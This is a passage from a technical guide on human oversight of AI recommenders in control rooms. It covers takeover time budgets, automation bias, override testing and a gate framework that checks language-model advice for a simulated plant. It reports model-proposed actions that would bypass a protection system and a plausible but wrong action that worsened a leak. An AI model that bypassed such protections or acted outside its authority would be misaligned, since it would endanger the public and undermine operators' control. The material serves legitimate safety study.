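On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's automated system was driving at 45 miles an hour, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes most of the sequence below, and WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* adds what the system detected 1.2 seconds before impact.

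| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| 1.2 seconds | The system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, and a one-second delay in braking began |
| About 1 second | The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended and a warning sounded |
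| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Uber's engineers had added the delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. They had also designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to brake in that case.

An operator cannot take over in 0.2 seconds. Without the delay, the warning would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, still too late for a driver who needed the average of 2.72 seconds. If the system had warned the operator when it first detected something, such a driver could have begun braking almost 60 metres away, far enough to stop on that dry road. The car's sensors therefore gave enough time for a takeover, but nearly all of it had passed before the software issued a warning.

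The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and doing too little to guard against their inattention. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, and had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

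The operator was responsible for watching the road, but Uber's time budget for taking over worked only if she never looked away. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, and a designer can expect some operators to look away during such a trip. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available while Uber's own system was driving, so the car had protection that did not depend on the operator's attention.

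### Why control rooms need their own figures

A designer should not use takeover times from driving studies for a plant. Most of the drivers received a request to take over, the danger was usually in front of them, and they needed only a wheel and two pedals. An operator may have to notice the problem without a request, find its cause among hundreds of readings and choose between many possible actions. The driving times also cover only the period up to the driver's first movement, whereas an operator's correction has to reach the equipment and work.

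The few response times available for control rooms are far longer. In the simulated formaldehyde plant, Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured an average of 276 seconds for people without AI guidance. That is about a hundred times the driving average, and it covers only the first step in the correction. Experienced operators might be faster than these participants, who were mostly students. However, the participants had come to the simulator to deal with faults, while an operator on a quiet night shift is not expecting one.

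Sometimes the operator cannot complete the correction alone. For the reactor fault, participants had to keep the plant running for 18 minutes. The experimenters assumed that a colleague in the field would have restored the cooling water by then. In such cases the takeover time has to include the colleague's journey and repair.

The driving studies still help show the direction of an effect. An audible alarm is likely to work better than one that only appears on a screen, and practice probably helps in a control room too. But the plant has to measure the size of each effect in its own trials.

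### When a safety case may count on an operator

Regulators in some industries do not let a designer rely on an operator to act if the operator would have too little time. The best-known rule comes from nuclear power. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems*, guidance for British nuclear inspectors, says that a plant should stay within its safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to start, adjust or switch off a safety system. The 30 minutes begin when the instruments show that the plant needs protection. Operators may act sooner, but the guidance treats those actions separately.

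It is important to include switching off because a hurried operator can make things worse. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling within minutes.

The American rules grew out of a similar concern. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, plants in 1978 depended on operators for some urgent tasks. After a pipe break, for example, operators had to switch the source of the emergency cooling water, and the size of the break determined how long they had. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) then set minimum times for such actions. If an action does not meet the criteria, the designer has to automate it or change the system.

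These times are deliberately long. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper from General Electric, explains that the criteria include conservative margins and delays, and are simple so that engineers can use them early in a design. No control room exists at that stage, so operators can't be timed. Once one exists, engineers can replace the assumed times with measured ones. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate, validate, track and document the time that each manual action requires.

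Chemical and oil plants have a shorter rule of thumb. Johnsen and Park cite EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems, as specifying that an operator can handle six high-priority alarms an hour, and they conclude that each alarm needs about 10 minutes. They treat 2 minutes as an exceptional minimum, based on the pilots who landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines, and who were very experienced and had an excellent cockpit. The 10-minute figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from a limit on workload, which does not show how long anyone takes to correct a fault.

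The reservoir's 13 minutes would pass the 10-minute rule but fail the 30-minute one. A designer with no measurements should probably start with 30 minutes and shorten it only when trials justify the change, even though a town's water supply does not need the margins of a nuclear reactor.

### What to change when time is too short

The AI should be allowed to give a command only if the slowest credible operator can correct the worst use of that command within the time budget, with some time to spare. If not, the designer has four remedies.

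The designer can slow the process down. If the recommender may stop only one pump during the peak, a wrong stop lowers the level by 1.5 m an hour instead of 3.0. Starting from 3.5 m, the operator then has 40 minutes instead of 13. That is longer than the motor timer's 30 minutes but leaves no spare time for a visit to the pump house. The designer could also limit the recommender to one pump at night. Filling the reservoir from 2.0 to 3.5 m would take six of the eight hours, and when the alarm sounded at 4.5 m, the operator would have two hours before an overflow instead of 17 minutes.

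An earlier alarm also gives the operator more time. During the peak, the alarm should sound when the pumps stop, not when the level falls. At night, it could sound if the pumps are still running when the level is above that night's target. With a target of 3.5 m and three pumps running, this would give the operator 51 minutes. But an alarm can come too early. Liang and colleagues cite research suggesting that drivers may mistake a very early request to take over for a false alarm. Operators may also learn to ignore an alarm that usually needs no action.

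If neither change provides enough time, the designer can lower the AI's authority level so that the recommender needs the operator's approval before it stops a pump during the peak. This would have almost no downside, because the town needs all three pumps then anyway.

The last remedy is automatic protection, which is essential when the time available is too short for any credible takeover. The float switch already protects against overflow. During the peak, however, a device that restarted the pumps after a wrong stop would have to wait for the motor timer, just as the operator would. The runtime monitor must therefore reject the stop command before it reaches the motors. To do that, it must account for the full 30 minutes the pumps would stay off, not only the 15 minutes until the recommender's next command.

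## Why operators miss bad recommendations and reject good ones

Even with plenty of time, an operator can accept a bad recommendation or make a wrong override, which means rejecting a good recommendation and doing something worse. Operators who become more suspicious of the AI accept bad recommendations less often but make wrong overrides more often.

### The price of catching an error

Suppose the reservoir's recommender makes 10,000 proposals over about 104 days, at 96 a day, and 100 of them are wrong. The operator catches 80 of the bad proposals but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 good ones, or 495. These overrides do less harm than accepting every proposal only if accepting a bad proposal does more than 495 ÷ 80, or about 6.2, times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

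Each further catch costs more than the last. The table compares three operators who are equally good at telling good proposals from bad ones but differ in how readily they reject them:

| Operator | Bad proposals caught | Good proposals rejected | Extra wrong overrides per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 56 | 99 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 80 | 495 | 16.5 |
| Suspicious | 93 | 1,485 | 76 |

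How suspicious operators should be depends on what each kind of error costs. If the timetable takes over after every override and wastes £5 of electricity, the moderate operator's 495 wrong overrides cost £2,475. The 80 correct overrides need to save only about £31 each to cover this, and a water shortage would cost far more. Suspicion therefore costs little when a good fallback controller takes over. It can cost much more if operators replace the AI's proposals with hasty pump commands of their own, because a wrong override could then cause the shortage.

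Counting correct decisions does not distinguish between accepting bad proposals and rejecting good ones. An operator who accepted all 10,000 proposals would be right 99% of the time, while the moderate operator would be right only 94.9%. A manager who ranked operators by this score would therefore favour the one who caught no bad proposals.

### Following the machine against the evidence

Automation bias can lead operators to do nothing because the AI raised no alert, or to follow its advice although other evidence contradicts it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students performed a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer that told them when a gauge needed attention. When the computer failed to mention an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97%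 for students who had only the gauges. When the computer recommended a wrong action, the students using it took that action 65% of the time, although their gauges were always right.

Professionals make such errors too. In an experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), all the airline pilots in a simulator shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed no fire. Pilots learn to react quickly to fire warnings, so operators of a slow process may be less likely to make this error. Still, the result suggests that inexperience alone doesn't explain the students' errors.

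A recommendation can also influence people beyond the information it contains. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes research on how Kentucky judges set bail, the conditions on which a defendant can leave jail before trial. An algorithm predicted how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. In 2011 the state added recommendations based on those predictions, and Albright found that judges' decisions changed even where the predictions stayed the same. At the reservoir, the forecast "expected peak: 1,020" and the recommendation "fill to 2.6 m" may therefore affect an operator differently, even if the recommendation follows directly from the forecast. A designer who wants operators to think for themselves could show only the forecast.

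### Rare errors and busy operators

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Some of these misses were probably slips of the hand, because Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer. Checking a pump proposal is not a visual search, so the percentages do not carry over, but letting an operator withdraw an acceptance is still sensible.

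A more accurate recommender makes this problem worse. If only 10 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong and the operator still catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones, the operator makes 8 correct overrides and about 500 wrong ones. Overriding then does more good than harm only if accepting a bad recommendation is more than about 62 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. In practice the operator would probably come to trust the recommender more, which would prevent most of the wrong overrides but let through more of the remaining errors.

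Workload also strongly affects whether operators notice automation failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engine gauges and the volunteers watched for faults it missed. They detected 33% of its failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. In a second experiment, people who only had to watch the gauges caught nearly all the failures.

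Busy volunteers seem to have focused on the tasks that plainly needed attention, which is reasonable as long as the automation works. Failures in the experiment were far more frequent than any plant would tolerate, so the 33% is not an estimate for a control room. The comparison between busy and undistracted people is more useful because it suggests that an operator who can find a bad target during a quiet demonstration may miss it while dealing with a burst main.

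### Skills that fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose the skills they need to take over from it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) is one of the best recent tests of this prediction. It studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel, and compared examinations done without AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards.

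The study covered 1,443 patients, in only the three months before and the three months after the change. It did not assign patients at random, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload may explain part of the drop. If the AI caused the drop, skill can fade much faster than Bainbridge's example of an operator who has watched a screen for years suggests.

Some skills last longer than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014), 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. An operator at the reservoir may similarly remember how to start a pump but struggle to work out how full the tank must be by 06:00.

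### Rejecting good advice

Experience can also make people too dismissive of a model. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people often preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

People are also less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) describes earlier experiments in which people who had watched an algorithm make errors often chose a human forecaster instead, even if they had seen the algorithm do better. The researchers then tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. In the first study, 288 participants predicted high-school students' percentile ranks on a mathematics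 test, knowing that the model was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

A second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model | Average adjustment by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
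| None | 47% | None |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.00 |

The size of the adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. Participants who could adjust it made smaller errors on average, because more of them used it.

This suggests letting operators make small changes to a target, such as 10 cm, without giving a reason. They also need to be able to reject the target completely, because a small adjustment will not correct a large error. An operator who could change a 2.6 m target only to 2.7 m would still leave the town short of water, and might feel in control while doing it. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how well people forecast on average, but operators also have to deal with the occasional night when the model is badly wrong.

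### Judges who overrode an algorithm

The most detailed study of real overrides, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), again concerns bail. It examines decisions in a large American city where an algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. Judges made the final decision and were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of those to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

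A simple comparison would have been unfair because judges who release fewer people will see less misconduct. The researchers asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge, starting with those it scored as least risky. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done, but the city assigned cases to judges almost at random, so they could estimate this from the records of more lenient judges who had released similar people.

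About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. Overall, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, so they could not be identified by their override rates. They seem to have used information the algorithm lacked more effectively. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of the other defendants,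 with no detectable improvement in the results.

A reservoir operator could overreact in the same way, overfilling the tank for weeks after one near-shortage. The operator may also have useful private information, such as a call from the dairy about a changed shift. However, the judges' failure rate is weak evidence of how many operators would do badly. A judge may never learn whether a detained defendant would have returned to court, whereas the operator sees the actual demand the next morning. An engineer can use that figure to calculate what would have happened under the rejected target, which gives operators a chance the judges lacked to learn from their decisions.

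### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how much results vary within a group. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

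The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, combining them gave a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person caused a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss shows both patterns with the same design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
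|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. If so, a plant needs operators who could do the job without the AI, and losing manual skill would make them worse at judging its recommendations.

Their update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers newer generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. Results were better when people and AI divided the work than when both did all of it, although the researchers warn that the division of work may not have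 caused the difference. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so errors may remain.

The 2024 figures are more relevant to a recommender that forecasts demand, because the update excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids. Neither analysis is enough to decide whether a control room should keep its operator. An AI that misjudges 27% of hotel reviews gives people far more practice in catching errors than a recommender that is wrong 1% of the time. The experiments also measure performance on the task, while an operator may be there mainly to prevent one disaster in ten years.

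### How reliance changes over time

Most trials are also too short or too simple to show how people's reliance on AI develops. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials dealt with the effects of repeated use. They propose separating the effects of first getting the AI, getting used to it, and losing it.

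Suppose a water company with many reservoirs divides its operators into groups at random. Six months later, it counts the mornings on which each group has enough water for the peak. Operators who have never had the AI succeed on 90% of mornings, those who have just received it on 96%, those who have used it throughout on 93%, and those who have just lost it after six months on 86%. The effects, in percentage points, are:

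| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate: first use against no AI | 96 − 90 | +6 |
| Habituation: long use against first use | 93 − 96 | −3 |
| Overall: long use against no AI | 93 − 90 | +3 |
| Skilling: losing the AI against never having it | 86 − 90 | −4 |

The immediate and habituation effects add up to the overall effect. A one-night trial would measure a gain of 6 points, twice the lasting gain, and would miss the loss of skill. Wang and Baiocchi show mathematically that a common trial design, which switches the AI on and off at random from one decision to the next, gives biased results if people gradually come to trust the AI too much, tire of its alerts or learn when to rely on it. They did not run a new experiment on people, so we still don't know which of these changes happen in control rooms. A single reservoir has too few operators for such a trial, but its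 owner can at least compare the first month with the sixth.

### Blame for departing from the machine

Operators can defend following a bad recommendation by citing it, but they have no such defence for rejecting a good one. The best available evidence that scrutiny changes behaviour comes from elected judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges soon returned to their usual practice, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed in the meantime. Scrutiny from managers could have a similar effect on operators.

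Accountability can also help, depending on what people have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer automation-bias errors than students who were not accountable for either.

After an accident, the person nearest the controls often takes the blame for more than they could control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver, but here the operator's blame shields the technology and its makers. In two of its cases, Three Mile Island and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447, public attention centred on the mistakes of the operators and pilots. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe fits the pattern. The operator and the company both bore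 some blame, but prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

### Whether human oversight can work

Rules that require human oversight may make this worse. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews such rules and concludes that people usually cannot provide the protection the rules assume. Police in London, for example, judged a facial-recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the output do not reliably remove automation bias.

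Green also argues that the rules themselves cause harm, because a human reviewer makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt and shifts responsibility from the officials who chose it to the staff who use it. His example is a Wisconsin court that allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they also used their discretion. He argues that if the court did not trust the score alone, it had little evidence that adding a judge would fix it. He thinks an agency that cannot trust its algorithm should improve it or stop using it.

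Requiring operators to override a minimum share of recommendations would be dangerous, even though some regulators suggest that people who nearly always agree with an algorithm are not really overseeing it. If 100 of 10,000 recommendations are wrong and operators have to override 5%, at least 400 of their 500 overrides will reject correct recommendations.

Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, where the right answer may be disputed or never known. A reservoir has a measurable level, a tested fallback and quick feedback, so its operator has a better chance of judging recommendations correctly. His argument still applies to any owner who adds an operator to the system diagram and then assumes the risk has been handled.

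Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, accept that oversight can be an illusion and that overseers can become scapegoats. Their answer is to specify oversight as carefully as any other safety measure. Someone must have the task, the necessary information, the ability to interpret it, and the authority, skill and time to intervene. Other people watch for slower problems, such as model drift, that nobody can see in one decision. The researchers measure success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. For the reservoir, a specification might look like this:

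| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Compare the AI's target with one based on the fixed demand estimate, and investigate any difference above 20 cm |
| Authority | Change the target or switch to the timetable without asking anyone |
| Information | Both level sensors, the age of each input and the previous morning's actual demand |
| Time | Ten minutes at 22:00 with no other duties |
| Longer-term check | An engineer reviews forecast errors every month |
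| Measure of success | Fewer and shorter shortages, whatever the number of overrides |

Gaube and colleagues tried their template on four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave the work to the other. These were planning exercises, and the researchers did not measure whether the template reduced harm. Still, it is a good answer to Green because it turns a vague promise of oversight into something an assessor can check. If the owner cannot fill in a row, such as the ten minutes without other duties, Green's conclusion applies and the AI should have less authority or none.

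### Which remedies are worth having

A second source of information is probably the most valuable remedy, but only if the system itself compares it with the recommendation. Skitka's students had accurate gauges and still followed the computer. Suppose an independent check, such as the fixed demand estimate, flags 90 of the 100 bad proposals and 200 of the 9,900 good ones. The operator then has 290 proposals to examine, almost a third of them bad. If the operator still catches 80% of the bad proposals examined and rejects 5% of the good ones, that means 72 bad proposals caught and 10 good ones rejected, compared with 80 and 495 without the check. The flagged proposals may be harder to judge, but even if the operator rejected half of the good ones, there would be only 100 wrong overrides. The check would leave 28 bad proposals uncaught instead of 20, so the runtime monitor still has to stop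 the dangerous ones.

A second person is a weaker safeguard against bad recommendations than a second measurement, because two people reading the same screen may both believe what it shows. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, found that two-person crews made about as many automation-bias errors as people working alone.

Manual practice is worth the small loss of efficiency. It preserves skill and may also improve attention. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that people who briefly took back a task from automation were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. Judging by Casner's pilots, operators should practise the thinking as well as using the controls. At the reservoir, operators could set the target themselves one night a week without seeing the AI's proposal, then compare the two in the morning. Emergencies are too dangerous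 to practise on the real process, so operators need a simulator for those.

Good experimental evidence supports limiting operators' workload, although nobody has established the right limit for a control room. The simplest approach is to give the operator fewer decisions, such as one target a night instead of 96 pump proposals. Too little work is also a problem, and Johnsen and Park advise owners to assess boredom as well as high workload.

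Rotation is useful mainly for operators who have to watch a screen continuously. Mackworth (1948) had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they began to miss more of them after the first half-hour. Rotation would do little for an operator who makes one decision a night, and someone who takes over just before the morning peak may know less about the state of the reservoir than the tired colleague they replace.

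Owners should also stop penalising reasoned overrides that turn out to be wrong. European aviation law, which Johnsen and Park recommend as a model for other industries, protects front-line staff from punishment for decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but not for gross negligence or deliberate violations. No experiment here shows how much such a rule would improve overrides in a control room, but it would take little to introduce and would remove an obvious reason to follow bad advice. The rule should not end all review, since accountability for accuracy seems to help. Managers can review a sample of accepted recommendations alongside the overrides, and ask whether each decision was reasonable given what the operator could see at the time.

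## Testing the override and keeping it working

Making the AI fail on purpose is the only way for an owner to find out whether the operators, the override and the fallback controller work together. Testing should begin where a failure harms nobody and move to the real reservoir in stages. Someone other than the AI's supplier should choose the faults, and the owner should write down the pass criteria before seeing any results.

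### Four stages of acceptance testing

The first stage is a bench test, which connects the real pump controller and its selector to a computer that simulates the pumps and the water. Engineers can start with a rough software model and add real hardware later, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend. In the second stage, operators use the real screens to run a simulated reservoir. In the third, the recommender receives live data but has no influence on the plant, and software records its proposals without showing them to anyone in the control room. In the fourth, the recommender goes into limited live use. For example, it might set targets between 3.5 and 4.5 m for a month with an engineer on call.

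Each stage should include at least these four faults:

| Fault | How to inject it | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen sensor | Hold one level reading at 2.0 m as three pumps start the night's filling | The screen flags the reading within 15 minutes, by when the level should have risen 44 cm |
| Plausible but wrong recommendation | Give the recommender a temperature of 10 °C before a 25 °C day, so that it proposes 2.6 m | The operator corrects the target in time for all three pumps to be running by 05:46 |
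| Lost network | Unplug the link between the control room and the pump controller | The timetable takes over within 15 minutes and keeps control when the link returns |
| Override during a queued command | Queue a pump stop for 05:30 and override the AI at 05:20 | The pumps are still running at 05:31, and the log shows that the controller discarded the old command |

While the recommender has no influence on the plant, testers can alter its copy of the data and send its commands to a spare pump controller with no pumps attached. Once it is in live use, they should inject one fault at a time, when the reservoir has plenty of water. For example, with the level at 4.0 m on an ordinary afternoon, the reservoir would take 100 minutes to reach its minimum if every pump stopped.

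On the bench, software can repeat the queued-command test hundreds of times, with the override arriving at a different moment each time. The most important moments are within a fraction of a second of 05:30, when a race condition like the one that stopped FirstEnergy's alarms could appear.

Testers should switch off the runtime monitor for some simulator runs. Otherwise it will reject the 2.6 m target, and the testers won't learn whether the operators would have noticed the mistake. The sessions also need plenty of good proposals and a limit on wrong overrides, because an operator can catch every bad proposal by rejecting everything.

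The owner also has to decide what standard operators must meet. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight can mean taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors or, most demanding of all, achieving better results with the AI than either the operator or the AI achieves alone. The reservoir's operators should have to show that they can take over and detect errors. Better joint results would be welcome, but the experiments on people working with AI suggest that they are too uncommon to be a fair requirement.

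### How many trials are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 5%, the chance of 59 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A run of 59 trials without a failure therefore supports a failure rate under 5% at 95% confidence. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

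| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

If operators need the override ten times a year, a 5% failure rate means one failure every two years on average, and a 1% rate means one every ten years.

The tester has to set the number of trials in advance, because stopping at a convenient moment makes the result look better than it is. An override that fails 1% of the time still has a 45% chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. One failure doesn't prove that the design is bad, but engineers have to find the cause. If they change the design, they have to restart the count of trials.

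Independence between tests is the hardest condition to meet. Software that receives the same inputs at the same moments will usually respond identically, so 299 identical bench tests provide little more evidence than one. The tester should randomly vary the water level, demand, timing and equipment faults within the range that could occur at the reservoir.

Repeated trials with one crew aren't independent either. A crew that knows where the selector is will find it every time, but those trials don't show whether a colleague who has never used it could find it. The crew also learns from each trial and begins to expect faults. Wang and Baiocchi account for this mathematically by letting each decision depend on the person's earlier experience with the AI.

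A rough formula shows how much information repeated trials lose. If each crew does m trials, the number of independent trials they are worth is about

total trials ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ runs from 0, when a crew's results are unrelated, to 1, when they are always the same. With ρ at 0.3, 60 trials with one crew are worth about 3 independent trials. Twelve crews doing five trials each are worth about 27.

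Few plants have 59 operators. If the reservoir has eight operators and each succeeds once, the result supports only the claim that similar operators on similar nights would fail less than about 31% of the time. The owner can still test the equipment hundreds of times, test every operator with at least one unannounced fault, and report the two results separately. The uncertainty about how operators will perform is a good reason to keep the runtime monitor and a generous time budget.

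Similar limits apply to the stage in which the AI's proposals have no influence on the plant. At one proposal a night, collecting 299 takes about ten months, and neighbouring nights have similar weather. Even 299 good proposals between September and June would be weak evidence of how the AI would perform in a July heatwave, so engineers should also replay records from past summers.

### Testing advice from a language model

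A language model needs further tests because it can recommend almost anything and justify it fluently. ADMITBench (2026) is a public framework for checking whether industrial advice from such a model is fit to act on. The model puts its proposed action into a structured record, and rule-based software passes the record through five gates:

| Gate | What it checks | Example of a failure at the reservoir |
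|---|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid | The advice names a fourth pump |
| T1 | The evidence exists, is current and supports the action | The advice relies on yesterday's water level |
| T2 | The record identifies the relevant hazard | It proposes stopping the pumps before the peak without mentioning a shortage |
| T3 | The action is within the model's authority and follows procedure | It widens the AI's own limits |
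| T4 | The predicted physical result is acceptable | The level would fall below 1.5 m |

An action that fails any gate gets no score, so a persuasive explanation cannot make up for missing evidence. Two more tiers rank the actions that pass every gate and keep an audit trail. Checking a reading, waiting, or referring the decision to a person counts as a correct answer when the plant's rules call for it.

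The first release has tasks for a chemical reactor and a distillation column, including one in which the model lacks the authority to act and must refer the decision upwards. It is a method rather than a league table of models. The most useful results come from Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, who also helped develop the framework. They used the gates on a simulated plant that makes acetone, with 20 fault scenarios such as failed pumps and a leaking drum. Without any AI, the plant stopped in 18 of them. The table shows how many scenarios ended in a stop when a language model proposed the response:

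| Check on the model's proposals | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the command is executable | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by the same language model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation of the consequences | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Gates T0–T3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Gates T0–T4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The gates made a large difference only for Llama, the smallest model, and blocking bad actions may not explain its improvement. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without the gates but started the standby pump when it had to complete the structured record. Vyas and Mercangöz think the record and the feedback may have guided it towards a usable command. They ran each combination once, so differences of one or two stops could be due to chance.

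In a separate test, the gates blocked 12 of 20 proposals that the researchers had designed to be inadmissible. The blocked proposals included attempts to bypass a protection system. A 60% success rate on prepared cases is too low to treat the gates themselves as a protection system.

In the simulated plant, a plausible but wrong recommendation made a leak worse. When the only check was whether a recommendation could be executed, GPT-5 nano lowered the set-point for a leaking drum, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes when nobody intervened. For loss of cooling at the condenser, which turns the column's vapour back into liquid, the researchers found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits. Acceptance tests should include faults like this one, because the correct response is to call for help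 or shut down.

Vyas and Mercangöz also paused the simulated plant while the model computed each decision. Qwen3 with all five gates took an average of 6.6 minutes per decision, and one pump failure stopped the plant in 6.9 minutes. All four models tested were small, and stronger ones might do better. But the simulation used to check their actions was a perfect copy of the plant, which no owner of a real plant has. An assessor should repeat such tests without pausing the plant and with an imperfect model of it.

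### Drills with the AI switched off

Even an override that works can leave the town short of water if the timetable it falls back on is out of date. Suppose the reservoir's recommender has accounted for the new dairy's demand for a year, but nobody has updated the timetable. One evening the operator switches the recommender off because its forecasts look strange. The timetable takes over and fills the reservoir to 3.5 m, which used to be enough. Peak demand is now 1,400 cubic metres an hour, so the level reaches its minimum 24 minutes before the peak ends.

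Mail & Guardian's opinion article *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* distinguishes the ability to override an AI from the organisation's ability to do its essential work afterwards. An organisation can lose the second ability gradually, and testing the override switch won't reveal the loss. Staff who used to estimate demand retire, procedures require operators to copy a number from the AI's screen, and the company stops collecting data that only people used.

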